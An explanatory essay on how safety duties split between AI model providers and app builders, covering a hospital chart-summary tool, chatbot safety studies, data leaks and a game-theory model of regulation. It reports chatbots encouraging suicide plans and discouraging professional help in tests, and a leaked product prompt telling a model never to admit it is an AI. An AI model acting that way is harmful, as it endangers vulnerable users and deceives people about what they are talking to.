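# Dividing safety duties between AI model providers and the companies that build apps on their models

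## Who makes an AI app, and what can each firm do to keep it safe?

Companies that offer AI products seldom make the whole product themselves. One firm, the model provider, trains a general-purpose model, which is software that can write, summarise, translate and answer questions on almost any subject. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known providers. Another firm, the app builder, turns the model into a product for a particular purpose and offers it to users, usually under its own name. A homework tutor, a bank's customer-service assistant and a tool for drafting contracts may all run on the same model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) identifies six roles in the wider AI supply chain: infrastructure, model providers, data providers, intermediaries, consumer-facing firms and users.

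If an app built on an AI model harms someone, the cause may be the model, the app, the way a customer used it, or the way these interact. Governments have begun to write rules about which firm must take which precautions and which must pay for harm. Whether those rules make sense depends on what each firm can control and see.

### One app, from the model to the hospital

Doctors spend a lot of time reading old notes, and software firms now sell tools that summarise them. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) studied one of these tools at UC San Diego Health. Epic Systems, which supplies the hospital's electronic record system, built the tool on OpenAI's GPT-4. A doctor selects notes from a patient's file, the tool sends them to the model with a fixed instruction, and the model returns a short summary.

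OpenAI, as the model provider, controls the training data, the training and which versions it sells. It can test the model at length before release. What it can see afterwards depends on how an app connects to the model. For customers who connect directly, OpenAI by default keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these may include prompts and responses. Customers with its approval can keep their content out of the logs, as a firm that handles patient records might want to, but they must then make sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that some serious misuse shows only across many interactions, while the automated checks on this traffic looked at each interaction alone. It has since added an option that links related interactions without letting its staff read them. Even complete logs would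 not show what people do with the model's responses, such as whether a doctor acted on a bad summary.

Many builders rent the model from a cloud company instead. Amazon Web Services (AWS) copies a provider's model into accounts that only AWS operates. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the provider cannot access the logs in those accounts or customers' prompts. The host controls the servers and their security, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks it may run for breaches of its own rules or the provider's. For most models no person reads the traffic, but Anthropic requires human review for access to some of its strongest models, including Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS then stores the content for up to 30 days and may review it, without passing it to Anthropic. As a result, the provider, which knows the model best, cannot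 see how it is used. The host holds the record of use, but it did not train the model and does not know much about medicine.

Epic chose the model, wrote the single instruction that every site used, and decided which kinds of note the tool would accept. The tool could handle up to 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for the notes and the summary together. Epic also collected ratings from the doctors, but it could not look into GPT-4's training. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, observe that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages.

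The hospital could not change the model or the instruction, but it could decide whether to use the tool, in which departments, after what training and with what checks. Unlike the firms upstream, it also had the patient's full file and a doctor who could compare the summary with it. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* similarly points out that the models behind AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a note, are proprietary, so a hospital has to judge the product by its output.

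The San Diego summaries were mostly useful but sometimes wrong. Ten physicians left written comments on 147 summaries. Kahl and colleagues counted 71 favourable remarks, 46 complaints of missing information, 27 about the length limit, 20 about confusing content and 5 about invented or mistaken content. One summary described a patient's severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as moderate. Some summaries with good ratings still drew criticism in the comments, so a builder that relied on the ratings alone would have missed some of the problems.

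These are counts of comments by a few doctors in a test environment in 2024, and the model was the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer models accept far longer texts. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a larger review by Asgari and colleagues that is more informative about error rates. It covered 12,999 sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. The reviewers judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

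A hospital at the end of the supply chain may not know which risks to look for. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons. Firms upstream keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. Sometimes they do not know that they have created a risk. Some risks arise only when one firm's component is combined with another's, so they do not appear until the product is in use.

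### The precautions open to each firm

Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* takes a notes-summary app as its own example and splits the work between the two main firms. The provider cannot anticipate every clinical use, and the app company cannot easily find weaknesses that came with the model. Drawing the lists out a little, a model provider can

- choose and filter the training data, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests;
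- test the model in general, including for dangerous capabilities;
- put safeguards around it, such as filters on what goes in and comes out;
- document its limits and intended uses for the firms that build on it;
- monitor use, and cut off customers who abuse it.

An app builder can

- choose the model, and the version of it;
- write the instructions that go with each request;
- add filters suited to the product;
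- check users' ages, which matters little in a hospital tool and a great deal in a homework tutor;
- test the app in its setting, here on real notes with real doctors;
- arrange for a person to review the output, and record the errors that person finds;
- secure the data, for instance through encryption and limits on who has access.

The builder's first two items matter more than they may seem to. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* reports that better instructions improved an intensive-care scribe, and that switching to a larger model with the same instructions greatly improved it again. The larger model's notes were longer and left out less, but longer notes could also give clinicians more to review.

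Some precautions work better when the provider takes them, and others when the builder does. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that a provider can stop a model from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than a hundred builders with overlapping filters. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) assign providers the tests that need direct access to the model or its training data, while builders analyze their particular use and report serious flaws to the provider.

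Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, an attempt at a full inventory of safety measures that came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, gives model providers more to do than app developers. Of its 15 measures, model providers are a lead actor in 12 and app developers in six. The inventory covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. For these models, the last item on the provider's list mostly doesn't apply, because the provider can't monitor people who run a model on their own machines or recall the model.

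A firm may also be unable to carry out a precaution on its list. Brown (2023) warns in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that the firm that serves the customer, perhaps a small business, may lack the power, access or skill to deal with every risk.

### Thin apps and fine-tuned models

A thin app adds little to the model beyond instructions, an interface and a brand. Nearly all of its ability comes from the model, which the builder can steer but cannot modify.

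Some apps are thinner layers over a model than others. Epic's tool looks thin because it uses a single fixed instruction, but less so given its connection to the hospital's records, which an outsider could not easily copy. Singapore General Hospital built its own scribe, Note Buddy, on OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes speech recognition in five languages and no fine-tuning of the model. As its own app builder, the hospital can rewrite the instructions when its doctors complain.

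Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, which changes the model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) treats it as joint production, in which the provider supplies the model and computing power, and the downstream firm supplies data and knowledge of its field. A firm that fine-tunes can fix problems that a thin app's builder can only work around, but it also takes on part of the provider's job. Barrett and colleagues note that fine-tuned models often have capabilities that the original lacked, and they advise firms that make substantial changes to consider the testing and documentation expected of providers.

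The builder of a thin app can rely on the provider's tests because it has not altered the model. But it also depends on the provider, whose new versions can change the app's behaviour even when the builder has changed nothing. For this reason, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) asks hospitals for contracts that let them deal with new risks whenever the underlying model changes. Building a thin app limits what a firm can repair much more than what it can check. Anyone can run a few hundred real notes through an app and have a doctor read the results, though a firm that charges little may not want to pay for this.

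### Five kinds of hazard

An app can inherit hazards from the model it is built on. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took care records of 617 older people in London, made a male and a female version of each, and had several models summarise both. Meta's Llama 3 summarised the two versions alike. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. Both models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but a builder who had picked Gemma would have brought the bias into its app without making any mistake of its own. Rickman's test needed only the models' outputs, so the builder could have run it too.

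The setting creates other hazards. An omission that would be a nuisance in the summary of a sales meeting can be serious in a medical one. At San Diego, the tool left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes recorded it. Kahl and colleagues think that using a single instruction for emergency doctors and family doctors, who look for different things in a file, probably contributed to the omissions.

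Faulty integration means connecting sound components badly. In a simple case, an app files a correct summary in the wrong patient's record. Neumann and Singh describe a subtler case, involving a hypothetical support chatbot at a company. An employee writes about feeling overwhelmed, a database adds recent messages about deadlines, a classifier labels the combined text a mental-health crisis, and a language model replies accordingly. The employee's passing stress leads to a formal report, although each component did roughly what its maker intended.

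Modifying a model can also create a hazard. A firm might fine-tune an open-weight model on clinical letters so that it will discuss drug overdoses frankly with doctors. The same training may weaken the refusals that protected other users, and the firm will not find out unless it repeats the safety tests. Partnership on AI calls careless changes like this reckless use and distinguishes them from misuse, where someone removes the safeguards on purpose.

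The last kind is misuse of a dangerous capability, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. If the notes app passes free-text input to a powerful model, a person with a login may be able to get such help. No hospital would think to test for this, because it has nothing to do with medical notes.

Sorting a real error into one of these kinds can be hard. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient in England whose test had found "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage. The scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient was told of a disease that the test had not found. The speech recognition, the language model or the instructions might have caused the error, and the finished note does not show which.

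### Duty, liability and contract

Three instruments can push a firm towards a precaution, and discussions of AI often run them together.

A safety duty obliges a firm to take a stated precaution whether or not anyone comes to harm. In England, a clinical safety standard requires the supplier of a digital health product to verify that the product is safe. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells hospitals to prepare a safety case and a hazard log under a companion standard, and to appoint a clinical safety officer. The suppliers' standard covers products that are not medical devices, including some tools that only transcribe and summarise for a clinician's review.

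Liability is the obligation to pay compensation after harm has occurred. According to Kahl and colleagues, a physician at San Diego who acted on a mistaken summary would be liable. In England, the hospital trust may have to pay if no other liable party can be found or the supplier has too little cover, because the trust cannot delegate its duty of care to the patient. The trust could probably then sue the supplier, a right known as recourse. NHS England calls the area largely uncharted. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* announces an official investigation, partly into how people understand accountability for these tools. The investigation's report should appear in summer 2027.

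EU law covers duties and liability in separate laws. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the AI Act assigns obligations to firms along the AI supply chain, while the revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to makers of defective software and components. The paper adds that recording a downstream firm as a system's owner does not by itself make that firm responsible for layers it cannot control.

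A contract binds only the parties to it. Anthropic's requirement for human review applies to a hospital app through terms of access rather than any statute, and AWS's terms make the customer responsible for whatever its users type. The patient has not signed any of these terms, so they cannot by themselves determine what the patient may claim.

Restaurants and their suppliers are subject to all three instruments, which makes food a useful comparison. Fast Company Middle East describes a hypothetical law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but asks nothing of large suppliers, who might then relax their own controls because they expect restaurants to check. The model provider roughly corresponds to the supplier, and the app builder to the restaurant. The comparison is limited because a provider that runs a model on its own servers keeps more control than a food supplier does.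 It can change the model at any time, may be able to observe its use, and can withdraw it from a customer within minutes, whereas a miller cannot alter flour after delivery or watch what the baker does with it.

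## What does competition on price do to safety in thin apps?

Thin apps are easy to copy. A rival can rent the same model from the same provider, and most of what the first builder added is a set of instructions. On OpenAI's GPT Store, a marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT, people who cannot program can make an app by describing in plain language how it should behave (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, *Towards Safer Chatbots*, 2025). An app's instructions do not always stay secret either. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied the instructions of 88 commercial AI products, taken from public collections of leaked or published prompts. The provider may be a competitor too, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell chatbots of their own.

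When products are this similar, competitors can undercut a builder that charges much more than its costs, so margins should be small. Small margins would not hurt safety if buyers could see which apps were safer, because those apps could then charge more. Buyers mostly can't tell, because they see the monthly price, the features and perhaps a star rating, but not whether the builder ran any test conversations or whether anyone reads the conversations that go wrong. Using the app reveals little more, since a user who is never in crisis won't find out how the app handles one. Economists call this a credence quality, meaning one that buyers cannot judge even after buying the product.

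### Two apps at $10 a month

All figures in this example are invented. Two homework-tutoring apps run on the same model and have 10,000 subscribers each. App A does no safety work of its own. App B filters inputs and outputs, spends $4,000 a month on testing, and pays people to read the conversations the filter flags.

| Per subscriber per month | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $10.00 | $10.00 |
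| App store's commission (15%) | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Model bill | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Staff, hosting and marketing | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| Filtering | – | $0.30 |
| Testing | – | $0.40 |
| Human review | – | $0.50 |
| Margin | $1.00 | –$0.20 |

App A earns $10,000 a month and App B loses $2,000. App B would have to charge $10.24 to break even and $11.41 to earn a dollar per subscriber, as App A does, because the store also takes its 15% of any price increase.

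Many parents might pay an extra $1.41 for a safer tutor if they could tell that it was safer. If they can't tell, some will leave for App A, and App B's costs per subscriber will rise, because testing costs the same however many people use the app. If half of them left, App B's margin at the higher price would fall from $1.00 to about 60 cents. For the same reason, small builders pay the most per subscriber for testing. With 1,000 subscribers, testing would cost App B $4.00 per subscriber, and with a million, less than half a cent.

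App B's safety work costs $144,000 a year. On purely commercial grounds, that is worth paying if it saves App B at least as much in lost customers, refunds and damages. This calculation leaves out harm that costs the company nothing, and a firm too poor to pay damages has reason to leave out even more.

Some real margins are larger. According to heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps*, several AI apps in Apple's App Store have been criticized for charging high subscription prices for services that ChatGPT and similar chatbots offer for much less. Such a seller could probably afford to do everything App B does, but it has little commercial reason to as long as its customers can't see the difference. Price competition makes safety work harder to afford, but a builder can gain by skipping it even when competition is weak.

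### What tests of real apps have found

Rodriguez and colleagues come closest to testing one model inside many apps. They sent prompts to 782 GPT Store apps for romance, cybersecurity and academic work. An automated judge, which agreed closely with human reviewers, found that 58.7% of the apps gave at least one response that broke OpenAI's usage policies. The researchers then compared the apps with the underlying models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Most of the violations originated in the models, and customisation tended to amplify them.

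For very thin apps, then, the model seems to matter more than the builder. But the 58.7% figure needs careful interpretation, because a single bad response was enough to fail an app, and some of the rules, such as the ban on romantic companions, are OpenAI's choices about its marketplace rather than safety standards everyone would accept.

A builder can also make a model safer. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) compares clinical answers from four models with and without added instructions about whether the evidence was sufficient for an answer. With the instructions, potentially harmful treatment recommendations fell from 13.2% to 3.3%, and the models asked for missing information in 63.8% of cases, up from 10.6%. The median answer grew from 143 to 186 words, so a builder that pays by the word would pay about 30% more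 for output, a small expense compared with human review. The effect varied considerably between models, so a builder would need to test its own model before relying on a similar gain.

Many builders leave out even safety instructions that would cost little to add. Lin and colleagues checked each product's instructions for protections in eight areas, including honesty, privacy and the handling of unsafe requests. Nearly every product had at least one protective instruction, but only 23.9% covered all eight areas, and only around 60% addressed unsafe requests. In 38.6% of products, at least one instruction worked against the user, such as "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant."

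The prompts still have gaps, but the average number of protective instructions per product rose from 15.0 in 2024 to 38.4 by the end of 2025. The sample is not representative, because it consists of prompts that leaked or that firms published, and it includes the large providers' own chatbots. A product that lacks an instruction may also behave safely, since the model may refuse dangerous requests anyway. Still, adding a sentence to a prompt costs almost nothing, so small margins can't explain most of these gaps. Some of the harmful instructions look more like attempts to keep people talking than to save money.

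### Companion apps

The worst results come from apps that offer users a friend, a partner or a fictional character. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) ran 5,000 questions twice on each of 16 popular platforms, once with the 100 most popular characters and once with 100 others. On average, 65.1% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for a group of general-purpose models. Even the safest platform gave unsafe answers to just under 39% of the questions, while the rate for every general-purpose model was below 25%.

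Many of these platforms use models they trained or fine-tuned themselves, so they are not strictly thin apps. They also were not built on the general-purpose models they were compared with, so the gap does not measure what the app layer added. The questions were deliberately difficult, and some characters, such as villains, are meant to say unpleasant things. But the characters also gave real-world criminal advice, and the platforms failed 46% of the questions designed to elicit adult content from characters that should not have produced it.

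*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested chatbots with long conversations instead of single questions. Liao, Lim and colleagues, most of whom work for Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, had a language model play six people in suicidal crisis, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow. They collected 960 conversations of 20 turns with public chatbots between May and July 2026. Another model marked harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a plan or discouraging professional help. The table shows how often a conversation contained five or more instances of such behaviour.

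| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps got worse when the simulated user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it. Replika's harmful instances rose from 6.0 to 18.0 per conversation, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. Companion apps referred people to crisis help far less often than the general chatbots did.

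The data don't show that the app layer is to blame for all these failures. Liao and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the failures come from instructions, training, product design or something else. Grok is a general chatbot from a company that trains its own models, and it did about as badly as the companions. The three Character.AI characters ran on the same default model and had very different personalities, yet their rates were within eight points of each other. This suggests the personality a user picks matters less than whatever the characters have in common.

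Some hazards of companion apps lie outside the conversation, so a test of the underlying model would miss them. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) reports on a walkthrough of five widely used companion apps, from sign-up to the paid version. The walkthrough found game-like features throughout and many dark patterns, which are interface designs that push users towards choices they might not otherwise make.

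### Leaked conversations

The same is true of data security. Chat & Ask AI is a thin app that lets users choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it claims more than 50 million users. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that a security researcher known as Harry gained access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Harry analysed a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users and found questions about suicide and making drugs.

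The builder, Codeway, had misconfigured its storage on Google's Firebase service. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) describes this as a well-known and preventable mistake and reports that Harry's scanning tool found it in 103 of 200 iOS apps. A related public register, Firehound, listed 198 apps, 196 of which exposed data. heise online notes that the criteria for checking apps are unclear, so the register does not give a failure rate. The register also includes apps unrelated to AI.

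Codeway reportedly fixed all its apps within hours of hearing about the problem. Even a company with small margins can take a precaution that requires only hours of work. More likely, nobody had checked, and no customer could have known.

These studies show that many apps behave badly and that some of the missing precautions were cheap. They do not establish that price competition is the cause, because none of them relates an app's safety to its price, its profit margin or what its builder spends on testing.

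### Testing the app as well as the model

Most safety tests examine a model by itself. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which small changes to a model's instructions, adding document retrieval, or fine-tuning on harmless data made the model less safe. An app may therefore be unsafe even if its model scored well.

GPT-5.5's safety results depend heavily on the test. It scored a perfect 1.00 on *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a set of harmful requests sent through providers' programming interfaces. But the public chatbot with the same model behaved harmfully more than once in about one in six of Liao and colleagues' crisis conversations. For an app for lonely teenagers, the crisis conversations are the more important test.

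Neumann and Singh argue for testing the whole chain, because faults like the one in their support-chatbot example arise only when components are combined. Some components run only under certain conditions, so a test without those conditions will miss their effects.

Testing the finished app from outside catches some of these failures but often doesn't reveal their causes. Neumann and Singh therefore also want tests of the model and of what passes between the components. Following those exchanges is difficult in a long chain that several firms control, but should be easier in a thin app, which has few parts. The builder can send the same prompts to the model with and without the app's instructions and compare the answers, much as Rodriguez and colleagues did from outside.

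### Could the market correct this?

Business customers can ask for proof of safety in a way that a person paying $10 a month cannot. GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, tested two public-facing chatbots before release, using 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder versions. Goh and colleagues at the agency report that people responsible for the chatbots had worried about attacks, and that the tests found problems early enough for the developers to address them. This is the agency's own account of two products, and few customers have its expertise. Still, it makes it plausible that governments, hospitals and large companies can demand proof of safety. There is little evidence that small businesses do anything similar, or that consumers benefit when a builder improves its product for a demanding client.

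Reputational pressure has a mixed record of making apps safer. Codeway acted quickly once a researcher contacted it, and Harry gave other developers a reason to do the same by removing each app from the register once its developer confirmed a fix. But this works best for flaws that an outsider can scan for, and here it worked after the exposure. Bad advice in a private conversation is harder to discover. In April 2025, Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) judged Character.AI, Replika and similar products unsafe for anyone under 18. Over a year later, Character.AI and Replika still did very badly in Singapore's tests. The two assessments used different methods, so the apps may have improved in between, but the public warning had clearly not been enough.

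User demand may even favor less safe apps. Wei and colleagues found that popular characters were less safe than others on 13 of 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. They suggest that platforms may hesitate to adopt strict safeguards that would make characters less appealing. The finding is a correlation, however, and users may like dramatic characters without wanting dangerous answers from them.

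App stores could in principle check what buyers can't. TechRadar's *Welcome to the ‘AI slop’ security crisis* notes that the apps on Firehound were in Apple's App Store despite its vetting. OpenAI uses automated and manual checks to review apps before they enter the GPT Store, yet Rodriguez and colleagues found chatbots there that openly offered romance, which the rules prohibit. Both sources cover only apps that were accepted, so they cannot show how many bad ones the stores rejected, but they do show that acceptance by a store is weak evidence of safety.

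The best-supported argument is that better models make every app safer. If most violations in thin apps come from the model, improving it should remove many of them at once, at no cost to the builder. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, reports that GPT-5.5 did significantly better than GPT-5.4, which had failed on 58.0% of prompts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores on *AIR-BENCH Live* only because filters at the providers' interface blocked every attack before it reached the model. Even a builder that spends nothing on safety gets that protection if its app uses the same interface.

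The builder still has to choose a good model, however. On *CAREBench*, failure rates among current and recent models ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0%. On *AIR-BENCH Live*, the models without perfect scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If safer models cost more, competition on price would push builders towards less safe ones, but it isn't clear that they do. Claude Haiku 4.5 is from Anthropic's cheapest range. Choosing a different model also wouldn't have secured Codeway's database.

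## Can a safety rule for app builders make model providers do less?

Since buyers mostly can't tell a safe app from an unsafe one, a government might require every app builder to meet a minimum safety standard. If a model provider expects builders to make up any shortfall to meet it, the provider can save money by doing less safety work itself, which economists call free-riding. The suppliers in Fast Company Middle East's hypothetical restaurant law do the same.

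If a provider free-rides, the app stays just as safe as long as the builder adds whatever the provider leaves out. But in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found conditions in which the provider withdraws more than the builder adds, so the app ends up less safe than with no rule. Their argument is a mathematical game that works out what profit-seeking firms would do, given each firm's choices and payoffs, and it uses no data about real companies. In a revised version published under the same title in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) present their results as showing what can happen, not as advice to regulators.

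### How the game works

The simplest version has one provider, one app builder and one quality, safety. It runs in four steps.

1. A regulator announces a safety floor for the provider, for the builder, or for both. A floor of zero means no rule.
2. The two firms agree how to split the app's revenue.
3. The provider invests in safety and brings the model to level β₀.
4. The builder sees β₀ and raises safety to a final level, β₁. Either firm can also walk away, and then both earn nothing.

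The payoffs are

U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

U_G is the provider's payoff and U_D is the builder's. The provider receives a share δ of the revenue, between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety in the finished app brings in r in revenue. The parameters c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for the provider and the builder, respectively. Because the formulas square the amount of work, each additional unit of safety costs a firm more than the last.

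The solution starts from the last step, the builder's choice of how much safety to add. An extra unit of safety earns the builder (1 − δ)r, so the builder adds safety until the marginal cost reaches that amount, at (1 − δ)r/2c₁ above the provider's level. The provider can predict this and, by the same reasoning, stops at δr/2c₀.

If r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the firms split the revenue equally (δ = 1/2), each firm adds 0.25 to safety. Safety is 0.25 after the provider's turn and 0.5 at the end. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a payoff of 0.1875.

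### A floor that the app already meets

Now the regulator requires the finished app to reach 0.49 and asks nothing of the provider. The rule looks harmless because the app is already at 0.5.

The rule gives the provider a new option, however. Before the rule, if the provider did no safety work, the builder would have stopped at a safety level of 0.25. Now the builder has to reach 0.49 or leave the market. If it does all the work itself, it earns 0.245 and spends 0.49², or 0.2401. The profit is only 0.0049, but that is better than leaving. The provider earns 0.245 and spends nothing, which is better than the 0.1875 it made before. So it stops doing safety work, and the app ends up at 0.49.

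Safety has fallen by only 2%, but the builder has lost 97% of its payoff. The work has also become less efficient. Two firms doing 0.25 each spent a total of 0.125, while one firm doing 0.49 spends almost twice as much.

A lower floor can do more harm than a higher one. With an equal split, the provider gets a payoff of half the floor if it does nothing, so it switches to doing nothing once the floor exceeds 0.375. A floor just above that level cuts final safety by a quarter. Floors below 0.375 have no effect.

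The same formulas give the outcome under other rules.

| Rule | Safety after provider | Final safety | Provider's payoff | Builder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Builder must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Builder must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Provider 0.5, builder 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

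A strict rule for the builder alone produces as much safety as the rule for both firms. But it leaves the builder with no profit, because the provider does just enough to keep the builder from leaving. In this example, if the floor were above 2, there would be no app.

### Why both firms can gain from rules

With floors of 0.5 and 1, each firm earns a third more than it did with no rules, even though the rules only remove options and the firms could have done the same work without them.

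This happens because each firm pays for all of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue from it. Both would be better off if each did twice as much. But if the provider goes first and brings the model to 0.5, the builder does best by adding its usual 0.25. The builder then earns 0.3125, compared with 0.25 if it also added 0.5, and the provider is left with 0.125. The provider can foresee this, so it doesn't make the extra investment. A floor on each firm solves the problem by making both firms' promises to double their work credible, which is why Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device.

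They suggest this might help explain why some companies ask for regulation. It might, but companies can have other motives, such as burdening smaller rivals, and the game does not include rivals.

Like a law, a contract could commit each firm to doing its 0.5, provided each could check the other's work. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that one can read their result as showing that simple revenue-sharing contracts are weak.

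### The two theorems

The example does not depend on a special choice of numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove two general results for the game with safety alone, which hold for any revenue split that gives each firm a share.

- There is always some floor on the builder, below the level the app would have reached without rules, that makes the final app less safe. Floors just under the unregulated level always have this effect.
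- There are always floors slightly above what each firm would have done unprompted that raise both firms' payoffs as well as safety. If the provider's floor is a small amount ε above its old level, the floor for the finished app is 2ε above the app's old level.

Both versions of the paper also analyse a game in which firms can invest in performance as well as safety, and the published one proves the two results for that game. They hold as long as firms would invest in safety and performance without rules, which they will unless work on one makes the other much more expensive. The second theorem has a further limit: if safety and performance work help each other strongly enough, the extra floors may not benefit the firms. (As printed in the journal, the first theorem puts the harmful floor just below the provider's own unregulated level. This looks like a slip for the final level, because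 in the example a floor just under 0.25 changes nothing.)

A safety floor set at or above the unregulated level cannot make the apps that reach the market less safe, because every one of them has to meet it. The provider may still free-ride on the builder's work. For example, if the builder must bring the app's safety to 0.6, the provider cuts its own work from 0.25 to about 0.05, but the app's safety still rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

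Setting a high floor may not be enough, because nobody can observe how safe apps would have been without a rule, and that level changes over time. Suppose a regulator sets a floor of 0.8 for the builder in the example, well above the unregulated 0.5. Later, better techniques halve both firms' costs. The app would now reach 1 without a rule, but with the old floor still in force, the provider does nothing and the builder stops at 0.8. The same rule that raised safety at first now lowers it. Because AI improves so fast, floors seem more likely to become harmful in this way than by being set too low at the start.

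### How the revenue split matters

A provider that receives a larger share of the revenue contributes more to safety without a rule, so it has more to withdraw. In the example, if the provider's share is 20%, only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 reduce safety, by at most 10%. If its share is 80%, floors from about 0.30 upwards reduce safety, and the loss can approach 40%.

These figures assume a fixed split. If the firms learn of the rule before they agree on a split, they can adapt to it. Laufer and colleagues rework the 0.49 floor example, assuming the firms choose the split that maximises their combined payoff. The provider's share rises to 87.75% and its safety work barely changes, from 0.25 to 0.245. The app still ends up at 0.49, but the builder now earns nothing and the provider earns 0.37. In this version, the rule mainly moves money from the builder to the provider. A builder might not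 sign such a deal.

Laufer and colleagues therefore also tried bargaining rules that give weight to the worse-off firm. Across 49,686 simulated combinations of floors and splits, some floors backfired under every bargaining rule. But the harmful floors covered a narrow range and reduced safety only modestly, while floors that benefited both firms covered a wider range. Backfiring therefore seems possible in the game but not a large danger, at least when firms can renegotiate.

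### Would buyers have to pay for safety?

Everything so far assumes that a safer app earns more. For cheap consumer apps, that is doubtful, because buyers can't see the difference.

If buyers pay only for performance, neither firm in the game invests in safety without a rule. Laufer and colleagues point out that safety therefore starts at zero, so a minimum safety standard can't lower it. Any rule that the firms obey is then better than none.

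The builder may still have to bear the whole cost. In the two-quality version with the same numbers, except that safety earns nothing, both firms start with a payoff of 0.1875 from performance alone. A safety floor of 0.4 on the builder costs the builder 0.16 and the provider nothing. The provider starts to share the cost only when the floor exceeds about 0.43, because the builder would otherwise leave.

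The finding that a weak rule can backfire is therefore most relevant where customers reward safety, as hospitals and government agencies sometimes can. For a $10 homework tutor, a weak rule is more likely to leave the provider's incentives unchanged than to weaken them. The better argument for also regulating the provider is that it can often do the safety work more cheaply.

Providers also have reasons to invest in safety that don't depend on app builders' sales. For instance, they sell their own chatbots under their own names. A rule for app builders doesn't weaken those reasons, so a real provider is unlikely to cut its safety work to zero.

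### Is safety one number?

The game adds the two firms' safety work together as if it were interchangeable. Some of it is, since both providers and builders can filter dangerous requests, but a builder that rents a model cannot retrain it.

A floor on the builder can backfire even when the builder is bad at safety work. If safety costs the builder 100 times as much as it costs the provider, the unregulated app in the example reaches a safety level of 0.2525, nearly all of it from the provider's work. A floor of 0.2 on the builder still lowers final safety to 0.2. The provider does a little less and leaves the builder to make up the gap at great expense.

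The result is different if the builder cannot do the safety work at all, because the provider then can't rely on the builder to do it. The provider has to meet the required safety level itself or lose the customer, so a rule for the builder works as an indirect rule for the provider.

Measuring safety as a single number also ignores that a rule may cover only some kinds of safety. If a law required medical apps to pass a test for invented diagnoses, the provider might do less to prevent invented facts, knowing that builders will check for them. That would affect every other app on the same model, including those whose builders check nothing.

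### One provider with many customers

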